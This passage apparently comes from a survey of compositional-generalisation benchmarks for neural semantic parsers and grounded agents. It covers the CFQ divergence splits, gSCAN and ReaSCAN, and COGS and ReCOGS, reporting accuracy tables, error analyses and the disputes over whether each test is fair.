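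Keysers and colleagues also made splits with compound divergences between zero and the maximum, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. A straight-line relationship with divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), while one with the ratio of average lengths in training and test accounted for only 11% to 22%. Length still matters, because the networks did worse on the split by query length than its compound divergence would predict. In the MCD splits, the training queries are on average 16% to 27% shorter than the test queries.

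The most common error on MCD1 was to leave out part of the query. For the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", the correct query needs clauses for editing M0, editing M1, directing M0 and directing M1, but the network left out the clause for editing M1. The training set contained 1,432 questions of this type with two verbs and one object and 909 with one verb and two objects, but none with two of each. Keysers and colleagues argue that a compositional learner should be able to combine the two patterns. All three networks failed on this question in every run, as they did on about 5,000 of the 12,000 test questions.

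Later sequence-to-sequence models trained from scratch made little progress on the harder splits, reaching at most 12% on MCD2 and MCD3 by 2021, according to Goodwin and colleagues. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* tested networks designed for composition and found the same negative correlation between divergence and accuracy. Researchers still use CFQ, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) treats it as one of four standard benchmarks, alongside SCAN, COGS and a set of questions about geography.

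### How much of the difficulty comes from writing the query

Only 0.6% to 1.8% of queries in the MCD1 test set failed exact match solely because they listed the right clauses in a different order. The query language matters more. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did better after researchers replaced raw SPARQL with a shorter notation closer to the wording of the questions.

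To examine sentence structure separately from query writing, Goodwin and colleagues used the same splits to test a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on. In "Did M1's female actor edit and produce M0?", for example, the parser must link "actor" to "edit" as its subject. The parser, Stanza, predicts these links separately rather than writing out a long sequence.

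| Split | Parser: questions with every content-word link correct | Universal transformer: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| MCD1 | 96.6% | 37.4% |
| MCD2 | 71.4% | 8.1% |
| MCD3 | 56.8% | 11.3% |

The parser also lost accuracy on new combinations, but far less. Parsing is an easier task than producing a full statement of meaning, so the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of SPARQL. The size of the drop also depends on the score used. Averaged over the three MCD splits, the parser got 92.9% of individual links right but only 74.9% of whole questions.

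In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations*, Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) asked models to judge whether a question and a query had the same meaning, rather than write the query. This task is too easy if the wrong queries are drawn at random from other questions, because they usually mention different relations. Kim and colleagues therefore used wrong queries that other networks had produced for the same question, which often differ from the correct query by a single clause. They generated the wrong queries for training and evaluation separately to keep test compounds out of the training data.

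The models were scored by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random matching pair of question and query above a random mismatched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary networks reached at least 0.99 on new pairs from the training distribution but only 0.83 to 0.88 on pairs with new compounds. New combinations therefore reduce performance even when a model only has to recognise the right query.

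Kim and colleagues then gave a transformer the grammatical structure of the question and the query, and allowed each word to attend only to words directly connected to it in that structure. AUC rose from 0.887 to 0.906, and to 0.966 when they also linked each name in the question to the same name in the query. Since these changes mostly remove connections, they concluded that an ordinary transformer can generalise compositionally to some extent but has difficulty ignoring irrelevant words. However, they supplied the model with correct structures, and working out the structure of a new sentence may be much of the problem. The scores are also averages of only two runs.

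### More training data

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy grew little beyond about 80,000 training questions and suspected that more data might not be enough. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *-CFQ (pronounced "star-CFQ") with up to a million training questions. They generated 9.9 million questions from almost the same rules but did not check them against Freebase, so unnatural questions, such as ones about a country's art director, were about twice as common as in CFQ. They used a transformer of the same size as before but trained it for 500,000 steps instead of 35,000.

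| Compound divergence | 10,314 training questions | 103,132 | 1,031,270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 41.7% | 67.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.4 | 16.2% | 39.3% | 77.6% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 13.9% | 56.4% |

At a divergence of 0.6, the accuracy gap to the random split shrank from 97 points to 43. Data helps much more than the earlier experiments suggested, and accuracy on the harder splits was still rising at a million questions. But the network needed a hundred times as many questions to get just over half of the test right, even though a few hundred rules completely describe the small artificial language. Even at a divergence of 0.2, it made about eight times as many errors as on the random split. Tsarkov and colleagues kept the network small throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how a larger one would do with the same data.

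Tsarkov and colleagues also studied the effect of adding rules to the language. Extending a base set of 412 rules to 799 roughly tripled the error rate at which the transformer levelled off, even on random splits. One extension added 43 rules, mostly for constructions such as "Who played in M1 and in M2", and enlarged the set of possible questions by only 28%. It raised the error rate considerably more than another extension that added 326 rules, mostly for words and relations, and made the set 26 times as large. They infer that new complex combinations of rules are harder for transformers than the replacement of one word by another in a familiar pattern.

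Adding millions of questions from a larger rule set even increased the transformer's errors when it already had 100,000 training questions of the kind used in the test. Tsarkov and colleagues mostly prevented this by repeating the original questions until they made up half of the training data. The harm came from the changed proportions, since the added questions did not contradict the original ones.

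### Whether divergence measures the right thing

Kim and Linzen object that the training and test sets of an MCD split need not differ in any principled linguistic way. In COGS, a researcher can specify exactly what is new about a test sentence, for example that "hedgehog" is the object when it was only a subject in training. COGS also tests combinations that never occur in training, whereas an MCD split allows the same compound to appear in both sets. From a low score on an MCD split, a researcher can conclude that a network handles new combinations badly, but not which ones.

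Keysers and colleagues chose this design because they think a split based on length or on one withheld pattern tests a single, rather arbitrary aspect of composition, while an MCD split covers many aspects together, especially if one uses several such splits. Random samples of training and test questions from MCD1 are hard to tell apart by eye, and no single visible property, such as length, determines which set a question is in. It is therefore difficult to do well on an MCD split with a method tailored to one kind of gap.

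The results of Goodwin and colleagues weaken this defence. They searched for the constructions that best predicted the parser's mistakes and found that fewer than seven seemed to account for the difficulty of the MCD splits. So a split may separate thousands of compounds even though a model's score depends mainly on a handful of them. The three splits also had similar divergence between training and test constructions of each size, and similar numbers of new constructions, so these properties cannot explain why MCD1 is so much easier. The order of difficulty also depends on the model, since the parser did worst on MCD3 and the universal transformer did worst on MCD2.

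This variation is compatible with the high R² that Keysers and colleagues reported. That R² covers the whole range from random splits, where accuracy is about 98%, to MCD splits, where it averages below 20%. Divergence can predict accuracy well over that range even if two splits with the same divergence yield 37% and 8%.

The method also requires a record of the rules behind each example, which questions written by people do not have. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts it by defining compounds only in the formal expression of a question's meaning. In longest(river), for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and the whole expression is a compound. This version requires every atom to occur at least once in training, instead of limiting atom divergence. A program then swaps examples between training and test to raise compound divergence. This makes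 such splits possible for real questions, but because the condition on atoms is weaker, a rare word can again cause a failure.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, report a result that contradicts the negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy. They generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN that differ in how many rules can build each kind of phrase. In English, for example, one rule builds the noun phrase "a cat" and another builds "a cat on a mat", which is also a noun phrase. Transformers generalised better when the training data contained more such rules for a given kind of phrase.

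The two findings may differ because Keysers and colleagues split one fixed dataset in many ways, whereas Moisio and colleagues changed the dataset. Divergence could then predict which splits of CFQ are hard, but not how hard CFQ is compared with other datasets. In support of this reading, Tsarkov and colleagues observed that, with the same divergence and number of training questions, accuracy tends to be lower when the splitting program has more questions to choose from.

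## gSCAN: commands that depend on a visible scene

In SCAN and CFQ, the correct output depends only on the words of the input. The meaning of ordinary language often depends on the surroundings too, as when a listener has to look around to find out which bottle "the small bottle" is. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis et al., 2020) added this dependence to SCAN. In the resulting dataset, gSCAN ("grounded SCAN"), each command comes with a grid that contains an agent and several objects. A model has to produce the actions that carry out the command in that grid.

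### The grid and the commands

Most of the grids have six rows and six columns. The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The model receives a symbolic description of the grid instead of a picture, so poor image recognition cannot explain a failure. The description has 16 numbers for each cell, which give the colour, shape and size of any object there and the agent's position and heading.

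A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of the target object and sometimes an adverb. The description always names the shape and may add a colour or a size. The possible actions are WALK, PUSH, PULL, STAY, LTURN and RTURN.

The command "walk to the small circle" can require different actions in different scenes. The agent starts every example facing east. Suppose a circle of size 2 is two cells to the east and a circle of size 3 is three cells to the south. The small circle is the one to the east, so the answer is WALK WALK. If we replace the circle of size 3 with one of size 1, the answer becomes RTURN WALK WALK WALK, because the circle to the south is now the small one and the unchanged circle of size 2 is the big one.

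Objects of size 1 and 2 are light, and objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy. "Push" and "pull" mean moving the object until it meets a wall or another object. A heavy object needs two actions per cell, so pushing a square three cells takes three PUSH actions if its size is 2 and six if its size is 3.

The four adverbs change how the agent moves. "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step (LTURN RTURN RTURN LTURN), "while spinning" means making a full turn for every cell, and "hesitantly" adds STAY after each step. Normally the agent travels horizontally as far as it needs to and then vertically, but "while zigzagging" it alternates between the two.

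### What each split holds out

All the splits except the length split use the same training set of 367,933 demonstrations. Each command appears there with an average of 177 different grids. The random split contains only commands from the training set, so it tests whether a network can carry them out in new grids. For the length split, Ruis and colleagues made a separate dataset with 12-by-12 grids.

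The baseline is a recurrent network similar to those used on SCAN, with a convolutional network added to process the grid. The decoder attends to both the words and the grid cells. The table also gives results for GECA, the data augmentation method that had worked well on SCAN. The scores are exact match, averaged over three runs.

| Split | Missing from training | Baseline | GECA |
|---|---|---|---|
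| A | nothing (random split) | 97.69% | 87.60% |
| B | yellow squares as targets that the command names by colour and shape | 54.96% | 34.92% |
| C | red squares as targets | 23.51% | 78.77% |
| D | targets to the south-west of the agent | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| E | circles of size 2 as "small" | 35.02% | 33.19% |
| F | pushing a square of size 3 | 92.52% | 85.99% |
| G | "cautiously", except in one example | 0.00% | 0.00% |
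| H | "while spinning" together with "pull" | 22.70% | 11.83% |
| I | sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.10% | not tested |

Split B tests commands that refer to yellow squares by colour. Yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the command always calls them something like "the square" or "the big square". Split C tests commands whose target is a red square, and red squares appear in training only as background objects. Scores on split B vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points.

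The baseline did well on F, almost matching its score on "push" commands in the random split. The training set contains 7,656 examples of pulling a square of size 3 and 32,738 of pushing circles and cylinders of that size, so it provides plenty of evidence that the square is heavy.

G is a different kind of test, because the network has to learn an almost new word, "cautiously", instead of recombining known ones. Accuracy rose only from 0.47% with five examples of the word to 4.63% with fifty.

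On the length split, the baseline got 94.98% of new examples that needed at most 15 actions right. Its accuracy was 19.32% for 16 actions, 1.71% for 17 and below 1% for 18 or more.

### Wrong object or wrong route

To carry out a command, a model has to find the target and then produce the right actions to reach and move it. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, point out that splits B, C and E test only whether the model can find the target, since the routes are like those in training. The other hard splits require something new in the actions.

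On D, the baseline seems to locate the target but fail to produce a route to it. Its attention is on the correct cell, and in 63.10% of cases the agent ends up in the target's row or column. The agent typically walks all the way west and then fails to turn south. For an agent facing east, a route to the south-west looks like LTURN LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the network cannot produce this pattern of turns because no training route contains it.

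However, attention does not reliably show what a network has identified. On split C, the baseline gave its highest attention to the correct square in 47% of the cases it got wrong. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) provides stronger evidence about split D. A transformer in that study still got 0.0% of the routes right when the target's exact location was added to its input.

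The baseline's 35.02% on E does not show that it interprets "small" correctly. When a command gives both a colour and a size, as in "the small red circle", the grid contains exactly two red circles. Picking one of them at random would be right half the time, and the baseline scored 53.00% on these commands.

The C score also includes lucky guesses. The baseline got 52.92% right on commands that described the target only as "the square", where at most two objects could be the target. On commands with "the red square", it got 8.48% right, less than the 16.67% expected from walking to a random object. It may have learned from the training data that red squares are never the target.

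GECA raised the score on C to 78.77% but did not improve any other split. It turned commands such as "walk to a red circle" into "walk to a red square" and changed the object in the grid to match. This made red squares the target in 83,887 training examples, so C no longer posed the problem it was meant to. GECA never generated the phrase "yellow square", which the network needed for B. It scored ten points below the baseline on the random split because GECA treats words in similar contexts as interchangeable, and gSCAN's verbs and adverbs are not.

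Other methods from SCAN don't apply directly. For instance, the equivariant network of Gordon and colleagues works only if swapping two words changes only the corresponding actions. In gSCAN, replacing "red" with "blue" may send the agent to the opposite corner, which changes the whole action sequence.

### Better ways to find the target

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt made their network predict the target's location before producing any actions, and used the prediction to give more weight to the likely cells. This worked well on splits B and C but not on E, where the network did much better if the command mentioned a colour. They think E is harder because the network must apply the same phrase to objects of different sizes, whereas B and C only require new combinations of fixed properties.

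Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, let the network compare objects directly. The network updates each object's representation in four rounds with information from all the others, and the command determines how much each contributes. A circle's representation can then reflect that another circle is larger. This raised accuracy on E from 50.26% to 87.32%, though with a standard deviation of 27 points over six runs.

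A general-purpose transformer then did better than both. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used cross-modal attention in both directions, from words to grid cells and from cells to words. The earlier networks had attention in only one direction.

| Split | Predicting the target first | Comparing objects | Cross-modal transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 87.31% | 99.08% | 99.90% |
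| C | 79.77% | 80.31% | 99.25% |
| D | not reported | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| E | 52.80% | 87.32% | 99.02% |
| F | not reported | 99.33% | 99.98% |
| G | not reported | not reported | 0.00% |
| H | not reported | 33.60% | 22.16% |

Without cross-modal attention, the transformer scored 31.42% on split B, 32.39% on C and 43.19% on E, but 96.69% on the random split. Accuracy on the random split alone would hardly have shown the difference between the two designs.

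Sikarwar and colleagues worked out how attention can handle new combinations in a simpler task, where a model only has to choose the cell that matches a phrase such as "red cylinder". They trained a transformer with a single attention layer and found that its score for cell i is approximately

Lᵢ ≈ 2 + Σ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over the words of the phrase, αᵢⱼ is the attention from cell i to word j, and sⱼ is a number that depends on the word. A word's contribution is large if the cell has the property it names. A red cylinder therefore gets two large contributions, a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. The network picks the cell with the highest score.

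Since each word contributes separately, the sum also works for a colour and shape that never occurred together in training. But the network does not always learn this procedure from its training data. For green squares, which appeared in training only as background objects, Sikarwar and colleagues report a perfect score after changing the training distribution.

Qiu and colleagues' transformer also needed a lot of data. Its accuracy on most splits fell significantly when they trained it on less than about 40% of the examples, or roughly 144,000 demonstrations of a language with fewer than 20 content words. When they removed one shape, one colour and one adverb from the language, it needed fewer examples, but still more than 80% of a smaller set of 110,000.

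### Relations between objects

Because many of gSCAN's splits were nearly solved, Qiu and colleagues created about 260,000 examples in which the command identifies the target by its position relative to another object, as in "a blue square north of a red circle". The grid also contains objects that match only part of the description, such as a blue square north of something else. Sikarwar and colleagues later tested a modified transformer on this task. They encoded each cell's row and column separately and added layers in which words attend only to words and cells only to cells.

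| Missing from training | Qiu and colleagues | Same, without cross-modal attention | Sikarwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random split) | 94.66% | 92.71% | 99.9% |
| red squares as the target or the reference object | 64.41% | 46.65% | 98.6% |
| green squares together with blue circles | 94.89% | 92.88% | 99.9% |
| yellow squares as targets | 49.58% | 10.76% | 99.7% |
| targets north of the reference object | 59.29% | 86.34% | 99.5% |
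| targets south-west of the reference object | 49.50% | 87.10% | 96.5% |

Cross-modal attention improved results on new objects but worsened them on new directions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their model overfitted to some aspects of the training data. The scores in the right-hand column are somewhat favourable, because Sikarwar and colleagues chose the best version of their model using a few examples from the OOD splits.

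The model of Sikarwar and colleagues scored 96.5% on the test in the bottom row of the table, which required it to interpret an unfamiliar direction in a description. It scored 0.0% on gSCAN's split D, which required it to produce a route in an unfamiliar direction, to a target south-west of the agent.

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) argue that gSCAN is too easy even as a test of finding objects. Word order is irrelevant, because the words in "walk to the red square cautiously" can have only one meaning in any order. Many commands also contain more information than necessary. In splits B and C, only about 62% of the test examples require both the colour and the shape to identify the target. If the grid has just one square, a model can find "the yellow square" without understanding "yellow".

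Their own dataset, ReaSCAN, adds relative clauses, as in "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Each grid includes objects that a model would choose if it misread a particular part of the command. On commands with two relative clauses, a recurrent baseline scored 52.77% with these objects and 89.81% when Wu and colleagues placed the extra objects at random. Both scores are on random splits, so gSCAN's high ID accuracy may partly reflect easy grids.

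Gao and colleagues' network scored 42.05% on ReaSCAN's version of the red-square test, compared with 80.31% on gSCAN's. It was also weak on longer and more deeply nested commands. Sikarwar and colleagues' modified transformer later reached 93.1% on red squares and averaged 82.2% over ReaSCAN's seven OOD splits. When they gave it the target's location, it scored 99.9% on every split, so nearly all of ReaSCAN's difficulty is in finding the target.

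The hardest of these splits tests nested clauses. A test command may ask for a red square "that is in the same row as" a yellow circle "that is in the same column as" a cylinder, where the final clause describes the circle. The longest training commands use "and" instead of the second "that is", so both clauses describe the square. Every model scored below 30%.

Sikarwar and colleagues consider this test unfair, because nothing in the training set shows that "that is" and "and" work differently. A learner could reasonably treat both as adding a condition on the first object, and their model did so. When they replaced the second "that is" with "and", 93% of its answers stayed the same. After they added 6,000 nested commands to the training data, the model scored 85.6% on commands with one more level of nesting. The dispute resembles the one about "jump" in SCAN, since the designers again counted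 one of several possible generalisations as correct.

### New directions and longer routes

Better ways of finding objects did not help with splits D, G, H or I. The best early result on D came from Yen-Ling Kuo and colleagues, whose network has a layout that follows the grammar of the command. Gao and colleagues list its score as 5.73%, while Qiu and colleagues list 11.52%.

Gao and colleagues blame the way these networks produce a route. A network receives only the starting grid and must output the whole action sequence without updates on the agent's position. A person would turn towards the target and treat the rest of the journey as a familiar task.

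Setzler, Howland and Phillips (2022) removed this handicap in *Recursive Decoding*. In their method, a program updates the grid after every action, and the network processes the new grid before it chooses the next action. They kept the baseline's architecture, but accuracy on the length split rose from 2.10% to 84.42%.

The baseline's errors explain why this helped so much. In 72% of the long examples, it produced the right kinds of action in the right order, but usually too few of them. It had to keep track of the agent's position by itself, and it had never needed to count that high in training. Setzler and colleagues could tell from the decoder's internal state how many actions it had produced, to within one step, 99.54% of the time. With the updated grids, they could do so only 22.43% of the time. The grid showed how far the agent still had to go, so the network no longer needed to count.

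Updating the grid alone gave only 3.11% accuracy on D. Accuracy rose to 43.60% when Setzler and colleagues also let the agent start facing any direction. In the original data, an agent that has just walked west almost never has to turn south, because that happens mainly on the withheld routes. With random starting directions, the training set contains many examples in which the agent faces west and the target is to the south.

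The same experiment casts doubt on Ruis and colleagues' explanation for D. An agent that starts facing west reaches a target to the north-east with LTURN LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, the same turns that were missing from the original training data. Yet the baseline scored only 0.28% after training on random starting directions, so it must also have had difficulty connecting the pattern with the new direction.

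Exact match also understates the new method's performance on split D, because it counts only one action sequence as correct even though two right turns have the same effect as two left turns. With the new method, the agent reached the target on 86.32% of commands that required only walking. Exact match does not explain the earlier scores of zero, though, because Qiu and colleagues' agent never stopped at the target in this split.

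These gains depend on a program that computes the effect of every action. Such a program is easy to write for gSCAN, but Setzler and colleagues acknowledge that it may not exist for more complex tasks. The program also changes what the length split tests, since the network now makes a series of short decisions that resemble its training examples. This approach may be a sensible way to build an agent, but it doesn't show that a network can plan a long route from the starting position.

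The method did not help with the adverbs, and accuracy on G stayed at 0.00%. Qiu and colleagues had found that their agent ended up at the target in 97.91% of these cases, so it could find the target but did not look both ways correctly on the way. On H, the baseline, both transformers and the method of Setzler and colleagues all scored between 21% and 23%, possibly because they succeed on the same easy part of the test set. A simplified version of Gao and colleagues' network, without the exchange of information between objects, scored highest at 44.82%. The full version scored 33.60%, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it became better at commands about objects but worse at adverbs, which describe only the agent's own movements.

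## COGS: new words in old structures and new structures

In COGS, unlike gSCAN, the answer depends on words alone, but the English is much closer to ordinary language than SCAN's or gSCAN's. COGS has 403 common nouns, 100 names and 113 verbs. Based on an earlier analysis of five collections of English text, Kim and Linzen estimate that its sentence types cover 70% to 80% of the sentences people use.

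### Sentences and logical forms

A program generates the sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building phrases, each with a probability. The program picks a sentence pattern, such as subject, verb and object, then fills it with words. Most patterns have a probability of about 5%. Within each word class, a few words are common and most are rare, as in real text. The rules that build a sentence also determine its logical form.

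For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is

`*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)`

Each variable's number is the position of its word in the sentence, counting from 0. So x₁ is the hedgehog, x₂ is the eating and x₄ is the cake. The agent does the eating, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk stands for "the".

The training set contains 24,000 sampled sentences, 140 single words with their meanings, and 15 examples that introduce words reserved for the tests, which makes 24,155. "A hedgehog ate the cake" is one of the 15. "Hedgehog" occurs nowhere else in training, and in the matching test it is always an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog":

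`*baby(x₁); *hedgehog(x₄); like.agent(x₂, x₁) AND like.theme(x₂, x₄)`

The model has to connect "hedgehog" with x₄ and the theme, although the only training example with that word connects it with x₁ and the agent. Other nouns occur as both subjects and objects in training, so the data contain evidence that a noun can be either. Some test sentences are harder because the object is in an embedded clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog".

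Kim and Linzen provide only one such example per word because people also need few examples. In one study they cite, children just under three used an invented verb in the passive after hearing it only in active sentences.

### The 21 cases

The COGS generalisation set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 cases. SCAN has a separate training set for each of its tests, but a model trained once on COGS is tested on all 21 cases.

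| What is new | Cases | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role of a word | 9 | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| The construction a verb appears in | 6 | "The crocodile blessed William" | "A muffin was blessed" |
| The kind of verb a noun goes with | 3 | "A cobra helped a dog" | "The cobra froze" |
| The role of a noun with a modifier | 1 | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The cake on the table burned" |
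| The depth of nesting | 2 | "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" | "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" |

The top three rows contain the 18 lexical cases, in which a known word appears in a known structure. The other three cases are structural. In one, a prepositional phrase such as "on the plate" modifies only objects in training but modifies subjects in the test. The other two involve nested clauses and chains of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor"). Training sentences have at most two levels of nesting, and test sentences have 3 to 12.

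A model that gets every lexical example right and every structural example wrong scores 18,000 out of 21,000, or 85.7%. A model can therefore score in the eighties overall even if it cannot handle new structures at all.

### The original results

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs from scratch. One of the LSTMs is bidirectional, meaning it reads each sentence in both directions. The lexical and structural columns in the table are averages calculated from Kim and Linzen's scores for the individual cases.

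| Model | ID test | Generalisation set | Lexical cases | Structural cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| LSTM | 99% | 32% | 37% | 1% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 99% | 16% | 19% | 0% |

The gaps range from 61 to 83 points. Scores on the generalisation set varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points.

The lexical cases differ greatly in difficulty. The transformer scored 99% on active verbs that became passive, 31% on "hedgehog" and similar nouns, and 0% on names that had appeared in training only as words on their own. When Kim and Linzen increased the introductory examples from 1 to 100 per word, the "hedgehog" score rose to 86% and the overall score to 63%. The structural cases stayed at or near zero because their difficulty doesn't come from a rare word. A transformer with about five times as many parameters did no better overall.

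In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the model stopped writing too early, and in 3% it wrote more than 1,000 symbols, over twice the length of the longest correct answer. Deeper sentences are longer, so they require unfamiliar variable numbers. Only 0.5% of the errors had the right structure but wrong variable numbers, and Kim and Linzen infer that the unfamiliar numbers are not the only cause of the low scores.

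The 0.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that stops before reaching an unfamiliar number can't get that number wrong, and it may stop because it never learned to write the number. Length is also a likely cause, since the models did worse on long outputs even in the in-distribution test.

### Parsers with compositional structure built in

Later sequence-to-sequence models did much better overall. Changing only the training settings raised a standard transformer to about 81%, but it still scored zero on the structural cases. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, 2022) argue that sequence-to-sequence models lack something these cases require. They compared such models with LeAR, by Chenyao Liu and colleagues, and their own AM parser, two parsers designed to build a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

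The AM parser first uses a neural network to assign each word a small piece of a graph and predict which words depend on which. A fixed procedure then joins the pieces with two operations. "Apply" puts one piece into an empty slot of another, and "modify" attaches a piece as a modifier without filling a slot. In "The cake on the table burned", "modify" attaches "on the table" to "cake", and "apply" puts "cake" into the slot for the thing that burns. The same two operations also work when "the cake on the table" is an object.

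The table compares both parsers with the strongest sequence-to-sequence model in the study, by Hao Zheng and Mirella Lapata.

| Model | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeAR | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| AM parser | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Zheng and Lapata | 0% | 12% | 39% | 89% |

LeAR achieved this with the ordinary training set. The AM parser's scores are more favourable because this version used word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model, and the training set with 100 examples per word. With the ordinary set and no BERT, it averaged about 75% on the structural cases but only 63% overall. It usually found the right structure but put in a wrong word, such as "Emma" for "Charlie".

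Weißenhorn and colleagues also tested whether the logical forms caused the failures by training models to output a sentence's grammatical tree, which has no variables. BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, scored 1% on modified subjects, 4% on nested clauses and 8% on nested prepositional phrases. A parser designed to produce trees scored 84%, 95% and 98% on the same three types. Length may have lowered BART's scores on the nested sentences, because it has to write the tree out as a long string, but length can't explain the 1% on sentences with modified subjects, which are no longer than ordinary sentences. BART also still failed on structural cases when given the correct tree as input and asked to produce the logical form.

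Built-in structure explains only part of the parsers' success. Without information about the distance between words, the AM parser scored only 49% on modified subjects and 41% on nested prepositional phrases. It could not reliably identify which noun each phrase modified, although in COGS this is always the noun just before the phrase. The comparison covers only models that existed at the time, so it doesn't rule out that a sequence-to-sequence model could learn the structural cases.

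### ReCOGS and the details of the logical form

COGS accepts only one exact way of writing down each meaning, though many are possible. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, argue that incidental details of this notation cause much of models' failure on COGS. They identified three such details and changed each separately, using an LSTM and a transformer trained from scratch with 20 seeds.

A model writes the variable x₄ as three symbols, "x", an underscore and "4", of which the first two are redundant. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, but "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. This may bias a model towards writing "x" where a name belongs. When Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore, the transformer's accuracy on names in new positions improved considerably.

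| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name seen as a subject, tested as an object | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| Name seen alone, tested as an object | 62.4% | 81.1% |
| Name seen alone, tested as a subject | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| All 21 cases | 81.3% | 83.6% |

The LSTM's results were less consistent, and the change alone did not significantly help with structural cases.

More deeply nested sentences in COGS are also longer, so they need variable numbers and word positions that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences and renumbered their variables, which made some examples longer without making any more deeply nested. With up to 3,072 joined examples, both networks improved greatly on deeper nesting and far surpassed the best published results. Much of the failure on deeper nesting in COGS is therefore due to sentence length.

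Variable numbers depend on word position. In training, prepositional phrases modify only objects, which come late in the sentence, so their variables have fairly high numbers, whereas a modified subject needs low ones. To add low numbers to the training data, Wu and colleagues tried moving some modified objects to the front of the sentence, inserting the filler word "um", and adding participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze".

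| Change to the training data | LSTM, modified subjects | Transformer, modified subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects moved to the front, and "um" | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases, written with the same symbol as prepositional phrases | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the zeros mostly to the numbering of variables, but the table supports a weaker claim. "A leaf painting the spaceship" is a modified subject, so the structure is no longer entirely new once training includes participial phrases. The model only has to replace one kind of modifier with another. The changes that only moved phrases to other positions brought the transformer to about 20%.

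They used these results to create a new benchmark, ReCOGS. It leaves out the redundant symbols, includes joined sentences, fronted objects and "um", and replaces the position numbers with random ones. "Mia ate a cake" becomes

`Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6, 3) AND theme(6, 21)`

Scoring ignores the order of the statements in an answer and the numbers used as variables. An answer is correct if its variables can be renumbered one to one so that it contains the same statements as the reference. "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" therefore matches "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because 46 and 7 may refer to different things.

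One version of COGS simply removes the variables, so "A zebra needs to walk" has the same form as "A zebra needs a zebra to walk". Wu and colleagues therefore consider the high scores on that version partly illusory, and they did not simply remove the variables in their own.

On ReCOGS, both networks scored near 100% on the ID test and above zero on every case, but the LSTM got only 13.4% of modified subjects right and the transformer 4.5%. ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall, largely because of its random numbers. The position-based numbers in COGS had helped the networks keep track of who did what. The COGS notation therefore made some parts of the benchmark harder and others easier, and it doesn't explain why modified subjects remain difficult.

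### Whether modified subjects are a fair test

All the training sentences in COGS are compatible with a rule that only objects can have prepositional phrases. Wu and colleagues point out that many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner could reasonably adopt this rule. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that the test may be harder than what children face. In a sample of speech to children, they found 13 sentences with a prepositional phrase modifying the subject and over 100 with one modifying the object. The sample also contained many standalone noun phrases with a prepositional phrase, such as "a disk from a game".

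Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, asked whether a transformer could do the task. Bruns hand-wrote a program in a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, and tested it on a version of ReCOGS that keeps position-based numbers. The program compares each sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as noun-verb-noun, and never builds a tree. It got all the examples with deeper nesting right, and 92.2% of those with modified subjects.

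This weakens the claim that structural cases require a parser that builds trees, but it doesn't show that a network would learn the same solution, because a person wrote the rules. An ordinary transformer trained from scratch on the same data averaged 88.55% overall but only 19.7% on modified subjects.

The program also helps explain the network's errors. Bruns had to add a rule that ignores nouns after a preposition when looking for the agent or theme. Without this rule, the program would read "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned. The trained transformer often makes this mistake, which fits the training data, where the noun just before a verb is normally its subject.

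### SLOG: more structural cases

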